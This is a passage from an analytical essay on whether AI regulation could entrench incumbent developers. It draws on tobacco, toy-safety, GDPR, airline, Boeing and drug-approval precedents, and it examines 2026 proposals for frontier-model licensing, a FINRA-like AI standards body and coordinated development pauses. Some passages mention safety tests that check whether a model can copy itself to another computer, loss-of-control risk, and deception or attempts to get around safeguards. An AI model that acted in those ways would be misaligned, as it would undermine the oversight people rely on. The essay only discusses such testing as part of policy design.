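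Some details of the law don't fit that theory well. Tobacco companies pay for the FDA's work through fees based on market share, according to Convenience Store News' *Senate Passes Bill for FDA to Regulate Tobacco*, so Philip Morris took on about half the cost, but in the worked example every firm pays the same amount regardless of size. The law also banned most flavored cigarettes but spared menthol, which protected Lorillard's main brand, Newport.

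Barker prefers a comparison with the American railroads of the 1880s, which resisted federal regulation until they saw it was inevitable and then worked to make it as favorable as they could. This comparison explains Philip Morris's fear of a ban and its interest in lawsuits better than a plot against Camel does, although the company could have had both aims.

The law also gave the public larger health warnings and limits on marketing to children, and it let the FDA order companies to remove harmful ingredients, though not to eliminate nicotine or stop selling cigarettes. Obama (2009) said in *Statement on Senate Passage of Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Legislation* that about 1,000 Americans under 18 were becoming regular smokers every day. Glantz and his coauthors thought the compromise gave away too much but credited it with many strengths. They also observed that even a flawless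 law would have benefited Philip Morris, the market leader, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo.

Evidence of the law's effect on competition is weaker. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), a paper mainly about European data law, cites earlier studies that found limits on cigarette advertising led to a more concentrated market. Reynolds therefore had reason to worry. But Philip Morris already had half the market before 2009, and the law applied nationwide, so no part of the country can serve as a comparison. Even if Philip Morris's share later rose, that would not show that the law caused the rise.

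### Toys: an exception for firms with laboratories

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toymaker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled more than two million toys in six recalls. These were part of a wave of recalls that involved several dozen companies and frightened parents about lead paint. Congress responded in 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. According to Adler, a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the law required manufacturers of children's products to have them tested at independent, accredited laboratories before selling them.

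The law made an exception for "firewalled" laboratories, which a manufacturer could own if it shielded the staff from pressure to approve a dangerous product. Claims Journal (2009) reported that Mattel had pushed hard for this provision and that seven of its laboratories were the first to qualify. Mattel had run its own laboratories for about 25 years, according to California Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*. It therefore resembled the firm in the worked example that already has the staff.

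Smaller toymakers resented this. Jill Chuckas, the owner of Crafty Baby, told a reporter in a story carried by the Honolulu Advertiser that Mattel's laboratories "were the ones that didn't catch the problems." The commission answered that Mattel had met the legal test, which The Toy Book describes as showing that in-house checks would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory. Other manufacturers could also apply, and some did, so the exception favored any firm big enough to own a laboratory.

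Mattel would have had an advantage even without the exception. Outside tests cost from hundreds to thousands of dollars per product, according to *CPSC Exempts Mattel from Toy Testing Requirement*, a law firm's summary of press reports. A $1,000 test adds $2 per toy for a workshop that makes 500, and a fifth of a cent per toy for a factory that makes 500,000. Neither allowing in-house laboratories for everyone nor forbidding them would have helped the workshop. Cheaper tests or an exemption for small batches would have helped it more.

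Critics have sometimes overstated the evidence of intent. Reason's *Plastic Politics* says that Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for the provision on firewalled laboratories, but according to the law firm's summary, that was Mattel's total federal lobbying spending for 2007. Mattel clearly wanted the exception, but there is much less reason to think it wanted the law, which Congress passed partly because of Mattel's own recalls. Trying to cut one's own costs under a rule is also different from seeking a rule to burden competitors, although the effect on competitors can be the same.

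The public benefit was that toys were checked for lead before children played with them. Claims Journal noted in September 2009 that Mattel and Fisher-Price had had no lead recalls since 2007, though the scandal may explain that as much as the law does. The difference in testing costs is well documented, but small toymakers' complaints don't show how many of them closed or how much business Mattel gained. The commission later took steps to reduce the burden on small firms, and commenters quoted in the CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations* said those steps had helped.

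### Personal data: effects without evidence of intent

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It gave people the right to see, correct and erase data that companies hold about them, and required companies to limit the data they process. Fines could reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Researchers have measured its effects on competition far more thoroughly than the effects of the tobacco or toy laws.

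Johnson and colleagues studied the outside vendors that websites use to show advertisements, count visitors and host videos. Their software visited more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, posing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the law's deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 percent. The law was meant to produce this kind of drop, since each vendor may receive a visitor's data.

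The vendors that remained were disproportionately large. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. The index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 percent, for all vendors and from 348 to 436, or 25 percent, for advertising vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google's. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell slightly.

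These increases started from a low level, and most of them didn't last. By the end of 2018 the number of vendors and the overall index had returned to about their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated. Websites may have become less careful about complying when no fines came, or growth in the industry may have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues put more trust in the short-run result because they had no websites unaffected by the law to use as a comparison. About three quarters of the drop in vendors came within days of the deadline, which is hard to explain by anything other than the law. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

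The mechanism differs from the one in the worked example. Small vendors lost share because websites dropped them, whether or not the vendors could afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large vendors because those vendors offered a better product or seemed less likely to get the websites into legal trouble.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger effects among mobile apps, but its evidence that the law caused them is weaker. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the entry of new ones fell by 47.2 percent. The apps that disappeared were little used, accounting for about 3 percent of usage. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which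 apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

To check whether GDPR was responsible, Janßen and colleagues compared developers in different countries. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. They conclude that the law's reach was too wide to leave a control group. But the numbers would be the same if something other than GDPR had removed apps everywhere. According to a critique published by the University of Oxford (2022), the lack of a control group means the study probably overestimates how many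 apps left because of the law.

Some of the exits do seem to be due to GDPR. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, 29.7 percent disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of apps that asked for none. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch one. It is therefore fairly clear that GDPR reduced the number of apps, but uncertain by how much. By one measure, the gain in privacy was modest. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 percent before the law to about 44 percent afterward, and part of that drop came from a trend that had already begun.

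Neither study presents evidence that Google or Facebook sought the law to weaken competitors. A rule can apparently strengthen market leaders even when they didn't ask for it. The French data regulator later fined Google €100 million and then €150 million, and Facebook €60 million, over their use of cookies. Those sums are small for such companies, but they don't suggest that the companies controlled the regulator.

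The websites' behavior suggests a risk that the worked example leaves out. If a law makes businesses responsible for the AI systems they buy, cautious buyers may choose the best-known developers, even if compliance costs every developer the same and a small developer's product is safer. Legislators could reduce that risk by giving buyers a reliable way to check the safety of lesser-known developers' products.

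## Licenses and government approval for frontier models

A government license could give buyers such a check. Nobody could release a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) without official permission. But officials would then also decide which companies may compete, which is why so many accusations of capture concern licensing.

### Where an incumbent could gain

A licensing law has to define who must apply. Legislators can base the threshold on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, or the developer's revenue or spending. A market leader benefits if the threshold is low enough to include its challengers, or if the law exempts models already on sale.

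Somebody then has to choose the tests. A developer might have to show that its model can't copy itself to another computer or help an amateur make a biological weapon. Many of the people who know most about such tests work for the leading developers, and a company whose own tests become the official ones already knows how to pass them.

The decision could rest with a government agency, private evaluators, the developer's own staff under supervision, or an industry-funded body like the one Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed. Officials may hope for a job at a leading company, evaluators want repeat business, and employees want their product to ship.

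A three-month review would also hurt a startup more than an established company, which can keep selling its previous model while it waits. A startup that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell would need another $60 million from its investors. Not every established company would welcome the delay, though, since it would also hold back whichever of them had the best new model.

The law must also specify what happens after a refusal, including whether the developer can appeal and which side has to prove its case. Large companies can better afford a long appeal. They may gain even more from an agency that is afraid to refuse anyone, because a license is then easy to get and still reassures customers.

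### From Altman's testimony to the executive order

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known early call for licensing frontier models at a Senate hearing in May 2023. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposes a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licenses of developers who break the rules. Models would have to pass tests for specific dangers before release, and independent auditors would check the results. Altman thought a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

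Altman asked Congress not to burden startups, researchers and open-source projects, and said "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google. Other parts of his testimony support his critics' case better. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said it had dangers but also a benefit, because regulators would have fewer cutting-edge companies to watch. He added that there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice.

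Gary Marcus, a scientist who testified beside Altman, also wanted an agency but warned that it could end up doing little except "keep out the little players." Not all big companies wanted licenses. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, resisted the idea of a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

Two years later Altman's emphasis had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that he told senators, at a hearing about competition with China, that ill-considered regulation must not slow America down. He could believe that and still favor a good licensing law. But whether he had wanted a license mainly to protect OpenAI's position or because of the danger, he had more reason to want one by 2025, since OpenAI had more to protect and the models were more capable. He may simply have adapted to a new administration.

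That administration moved toward oversight in 2026 without requiring it. According to EY, it announced on May 5 that several leading developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing center access to models before release. President Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on May 21 but postponed the signing. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, and other technology leaders. Trump's own reason, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), was concern that the policy could dull America's technological edge.

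*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order Trump signed on June 2, directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," and developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days. The order counts those days back from a model's release to other "trusted partners," which could come earlier than the public release cited in news reports. Under one clause, nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

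A voluntary scheme removes the main way to exclude a rival, because nobody can be refused a license. Some smaller advantages remain, since the government helps choose the trusted partners and early access to a powerful model is valuable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses more on the risk that the scheme will miss dangers, because developers can decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short.

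Even so, on June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme." Without a licensing law, the government can still decide which models people may use, but it may do so case by case, with no test that developers can prepare for. The temporary restriction on Anthropic also counts against the idea that the company controlled its regulators.

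### Anthropic's proposal and Congress

Dario Amodei had published his own plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the day before. In it, he explains that Anthropic had previously supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices, because nobody yet knew which risks to regulate. He thought the hacking abilities of the company's Mythos model had changed that. He now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airplanes. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for the risk of losing control of it, and for automated research that could make those dangers worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

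OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's outside evaluator could not block a release.

The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airplane until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without waiting for permission. It would have to publish test results with the model and a risk report at least every six months, and regularly hire an independent evaluator to review that report.

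A government agency could intervene if the developer skipped one of these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if either found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests that governments could start with a lighter version. The framework is therefore closer to inspection than to licensing, although the essay's language would also support a stricter law.

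ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Altman and xAI's Elon Musk were also calling for more government oversight, which can mean much less than a license. Still, when three fierce competitors ask for oversight at once, one of them is less likely to be plotting against the other two, though all three would gain from keeping out a fourth. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy."

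Congress was not close to creating a license either. In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*, the bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which contains the bill's text, excludes risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere in similar form, such as in a textbook.

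Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7 that gives the government a larger role. Under the framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards, including for open-source models. Government and outside testers would examine models continuously, and auditors would check compliance. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, Cantwell had earlier argued that the national laboratories and government experts on cyberattacks, biological defense and nuclear security should lead testing.

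Cantwell's framework has no legislative text and leaves enforcement open. A committee aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties, but it isn't clear whether an agency could stop a release. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, was working on a separate bill without her. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted "independent judges" of safety and a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also accepted that a federal framework could help, but only if it replaced state rules. AI & Tech Brief noted that Republicans would need votes from at least seven Senate Democrats to pass a national standard. By early December, Congress had enacted none of these plans.

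### Sacks's "DMV for AI"

In August 2026 Sacks called the agency Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI," after the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval," according to Kahn, and a handicap against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints.

A new model may be the best available for only six months, and a two-month wait for a license would use up a third of that time. The licensing agency would have to define danger, and it would probably learn how from the companies with the largest safety teams. It could also delay a company that the president disliked and blame the tests, and the company might never be able to prove the real reason.

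Open models, which anyone can download and modify, would fit such a system badly. Many of their developers earn too little from them directly to pay for testing. They also can't recall a model once people have copies, so a cautious agency might reject an open model and approve a closed one with the same abilities. Companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic, would then lose a free competitor. But the inability to recall a dangerous open model is also the best reason to test it before release. Sacks and Amodei disagree most sharply here, because a rule that treats open and closed models alike would either burden open developers or miss the releases that nobody can undo.

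A critic could also point out that Amodei's essay asks for stricter rules on AI but faster approval of drugs, many of which he expects AI to help discover. That combination would suit a company that sells AI to drug makers. Amodei argues that AI creates new dangers quickly, whereas drug regulators may be unable to handle a flood of safer and more effective medicines. He could be right even though his position suits Anthropic.

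The argument about China is weaker than Sacks made it sound. Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. China also makes companies clear public chatbots with its internet regulator, mainly for political control. A slow American agency could still reduce American developers' lead.

### Who Anthropic's thresholds would spare

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors." He said many of the rules the company had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models.

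His essay alone doesn't show this, because the only limit it mentions is "a threshold of compute." Anthropic's framework sets that threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model. A modern AI chip that performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations per second would need about seven million hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford.

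The framework protects small companies by covering a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If Congress adopted the computing threshold without this financial one, most of the exemption would disappear. Anthropic has at least moved in the direction Amodei described. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, its paper on an earlier and lighter proposal, suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million.

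His reply is less convincing for medium-sized challengers. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn. The framework would also cover a competitor with $500 million in revenue, less than a hundredth of Anthropic's. If compliance cost each company $30 million a year, as in the entry model, it would take 6 percent of the competitor's revenue and about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's. Anthropic would also have less new work because it already publishes a safety framework and test results for its models.

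The framework would exempt small open-source developers because of their size. It would still cover large companies that release open models, and they would have to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, from theft even if they planned to give them away. Amodei said he wanted to "leave room for open-weights models," but the framework's rules for developers don't explain how.

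Anthropic's answer to the concern about political favoritism is fairly strong. The framework limits the agency to four kinds of risk, requires it to treat equally capable models alike, and gives developers a quick appeal to the courts. Anthropic also suggests that the agency could be required to sue before it imposes a penalty. A company under those rules would have more protection than Anthropic had in June.

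### Airlines: an agency that asked whether newcomers were needed

The Civil Aeronautics Board is the precedent that best supports Sacks. Congress set up the licensing system in 1938 with the support of the established airlines. Sixteen large carriers, known as trunk airlines, received permanent rights to the routes they already flew. Anyone else had to prove that "public convenience and necessity" required more service, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it did not. The board also controlled fares.

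Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies to enter the scheduled airline business, and it approved none. It admitted no new trunk airline in 40 years, while mergers reduced the original sixteen to ten. This raised fares. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only within California and so was outside the board's control, charged about half as much in the mid-1970s as the regulated airlines did for trips of similar length.

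Congress deregulated the airline industry in 1978, and dozens of new airlines started flying. They no longer needed an economic license, but they still had to satisfy the FAA that they could operate safely. Airlines had needed a safety license for years before deregulation too, so that requirement had not kept newcomers out.

Altman, Amodei and Cantwell all proposed to judge whether a model is dangerous, not whether the market needs another one. None of them would let existing developers object to a newcomer or let the government set prices. Their proposals therefore share few of the features that made the board so harmful, unless Congress adds them. Altman's remark about having fewer companies to watch shows how that might happen. An agency that found a small industry easier to supervise could start to treat each additional developer as a risk in itself.

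### Boeing: inspectors on the company's payroll

The FAA, the example Amodei chose, has a good record overall. American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the agency has never had enough engineers to check every part of every airplane, and it has long authorized manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking for it.

Boeing employees did much of that work on the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the airplane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development the company made the software more powerful, and it did not properly explain the change to the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn. The pilots' manual left the software out. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later uncovered a 2016 internal survey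 in which 39 percent of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work reported undue pressure.

The FAA also failed to use the power it had. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the airplane keep flying until the second crash, and grounded it only after most other countries had.

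Boeing benefited from weak checks while it was rushing to compete with Airbus, rather than using the approval system to shut out a rival, which fits what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture. A rule also let it certify the MAX as a new version of a 1960s design, which spared it some modern requirements. A newcomer couldn't do this because it has no old design to amend. AI developers could use version numbers in a similar way. Under Anthropic's framework, a new model needs a new published assessment only if it is "materially more capable" or has materially weaker safeguards, and the developer would be the first to judge that.

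A frontier AI regulator would share the FAA's main weakness, because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal predicted that companies would "run circles around" an agency without its own scientific experts. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. AI testers also have no equivalent of the decades of crash investigations from which aviation engineers learned what to look for.

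One of Anthropic's protections against political abuse could make this weakness worse, because it would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. An agency that suspected a danger would have to wait for the developer or the evaluator to report it, or show that the evaluation had been inadequate. Cantwell's plan to have government experts test models would do more to prevent another MAX, if Congress paid for the experts.

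### Drugs: prevented harm and invisible delay

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States, where doctors had given patients samples of the unapproved drug.

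Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since the law passed. Introductions also fell in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of the decline. But some useful drugs, including several for heart disease, reached American patients years after Europeans had them.

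Drug reviewers have a reason to be slow. They may face a congressional hearing if they approve a drug that harms identifiable people, but when they delay a good drug, the patients who die usually never learn that it could have saved them. Officials who approve AI models would face the same incentive, since the public would notice an attack carried out with an approved model much more readily than the lost benefits of a delayed one.

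AI reviews need not take as long, however. Amodei complains that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, but most of that time goes to trials in people. The FDA's own review of a finished application now usually takes about a year or less. Testing whether a model will write malicious code can take days, because testers don't have to wait for a disease to run its course. Some AI dangers may take longer to find, and a short test before release would not catch those that appear only when millions of people use a model.

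Drug approval has also left room for small biotechnology companies, which now originate more than half of new American drugs. Many, however, sell the drug or the whole company to a larger firm before the drug reaches the market. Small companies can raise money for years of trials because patents protect a successful drug from copies. An AI startup has no comparable protection, and a rival may overtake its model in months, so a delay that a drug company can survive could ruin the startup.

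Typical review times at the FDA fell from about two years to about one after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. The fee for a new drug application now exceeds $4 million, but a small company can have it waived for its first application. But Daniel Carpenter, the co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and his colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. A 30-day limit on reviews of AI models would protect startups from a long wait, but an agency with too few testers would have to approve some models without properly examining them.

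## Industry-funded regulators, antitrust exemptions and liability shields

AI companies could pay for those testers themselves, as American stockbrokers have long paid for most of their own supervision. The brokers' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI, and several of his rivals praised the idea. AI companies have also sought permission to slow development together, which antitrust law may forbid, and a California bill offered developers protection from some lawsuits if they met a private standard. These measures could make AI safer, but they could also be worth a lot to the companies even without improving safety.

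### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. It tests and registers brokers, inspects firms, fines or expels those that break its rules, and runs the arbitration hearings where customers seek compensation. The firms pay for this through fees based mainly on their revenue, trading and number of brokers.

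The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board includes people from the industry, but public governors must outnumber them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, mention a concern that this safeguard weakens over time as the public governors acquire conflicts of interest.

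In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body can't exercise that much government power alone. For the same reason, a private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would probably need a federal agency to oversee it.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body modeled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. He wanted it to have enough money to attract top researchers and pay for the computing power needed for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wanted independent members to hold a majority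 and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and a model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

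The mandatory stage would amount to a license, yet *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks thought Hassabis's idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. The following month, Sacks mocked Amodei's aviation-style agency as a DMV. Kahn also reports an objection from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who wanted a precise roadmap from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one. Hassabis says only that the change could come quickly once the tests are "effective and robust." Without a deadline, companies that disliked the mandatory stage could keep arguing that the tests weren't ready.

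The body would update the thresholds as AI improves, which raises a different problem. If they rise along with the best models, a startup a year behind the leaders stays exempt, which is good for competition. But a model remains just as dangerous after a better one is released. Suppose that models scoring 70 or more can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the body raises the frontier threshold from 70 to 85. A new model that scores 75 would be exempt from a test that was required for an equally dangerous model the year before. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous abilities could exist in open models beyond any government's control. The body could keep the threshold for dangerous abilities fixed, but then more small developers would have to submit their models each year.

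The body would also depend on very few payers, whereas FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms. If six AI companies shared the cost equally, losing one would remove a sixth of the budget, and during the voluntary stage an unhappy company could also withhold its next model. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies commit to several years of funding and access, including access to models they use only internally. They would also let companies pay for shared testing tools but have only neutral funders pay for writing the standards. That would reduce the conflict of interest that also affects paid audits, though it leaves open who the neutral funders are.

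### From a draft order to a one-page accord

The Trump administration was working on a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would give a larger role in setting safety standards to Silicon Valley and to Wall Street, which worried about AI-driven cyberattacks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan in July, and Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC's authority covers securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the new body could force anyone to submit a model.

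Officials circulated a draft executive order to create the self-regulatory organization, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The companies had meanwhile begun working on one themselves, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed their work on September 15.

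Two weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks on the companies, including reviews by outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it leaves the companies to police themselves, as *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start."

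FINRA gets most of its force from compulsory membership and a federal agency that can overrule it. The accord has neither, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations that might supply them. In early December the accord still appeared to be the closest thing the United States had to a FINRA for AI, and the working body Hassabis had hoped for by the end of the year looked unlikely.

### Permission to slow down together

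Like Hassabis, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted a way to slow down AI development. In July they asked the government to help build the tools to do so if it ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had already said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against doing so.

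The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, normally including agreements to fix prices or limit output. A joint pause in AI development looks like an agreement to limit output.

Suppose three companies sell equally good models, and each spends $10 billion a year on a better one mainly to keep up with the other two. If all three stop for a year, each saves $10 billion and loses no customers to the others. Their customers wait longer for better models, and the companies have less reason to cut prices on the old ones. A cartel would want this agreement even if AI were harmless, and companies that sincerely feared their next models might sign the same one.

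The legal risk depends on how the pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until they have met agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no company can count on the others. A formal contract solves that problem but is the version most likely to be illegal. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Promises, notices and penalties make a pause effective, but they are also good evidence of a conspiracy.

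The companies couldn't rely on safety as an antitrust defense. In the 1970s an association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and defended the ban by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, whose worst risks fall on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company that lost could owe triple damages, and a promise from federal officials not to sue would not bind the states.

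If a law required developers to stop at a certain danger level, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Congress could also exempt the companies from antitrust law, but exemptions have a bad history. In 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which could shield airlines from antitrust law, let American, TWA and United agree to cut flights on several cross-country routes because they had too many empty seats. After the oil embargo of 1973, the airlines could also justify the cuts as a way to save fuel. The cuts did save fuel, but they also helped the airlines fill their planes. AI companies have been accused of colluding too. In 2010 Google, Apple and four other companies settled government charges that they had agreed not to recruit each other's employees.

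*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier that year. AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In investors' slang, a moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors.

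That accusation is plausible only for some kinds of slowdown. If only the leading American companies paused, competitors such as the Chinese startup Moonshot would catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, already rivaled more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The leaders would gain much more if the government also stopped everyone behind them, or if the exemption were broad enough to let them discuss prices, salaries or which customers to serve. Even a pause limited to the leaders would save them money, so they could still want one for the wrong reasons if they thought their competitors were far enough behind.

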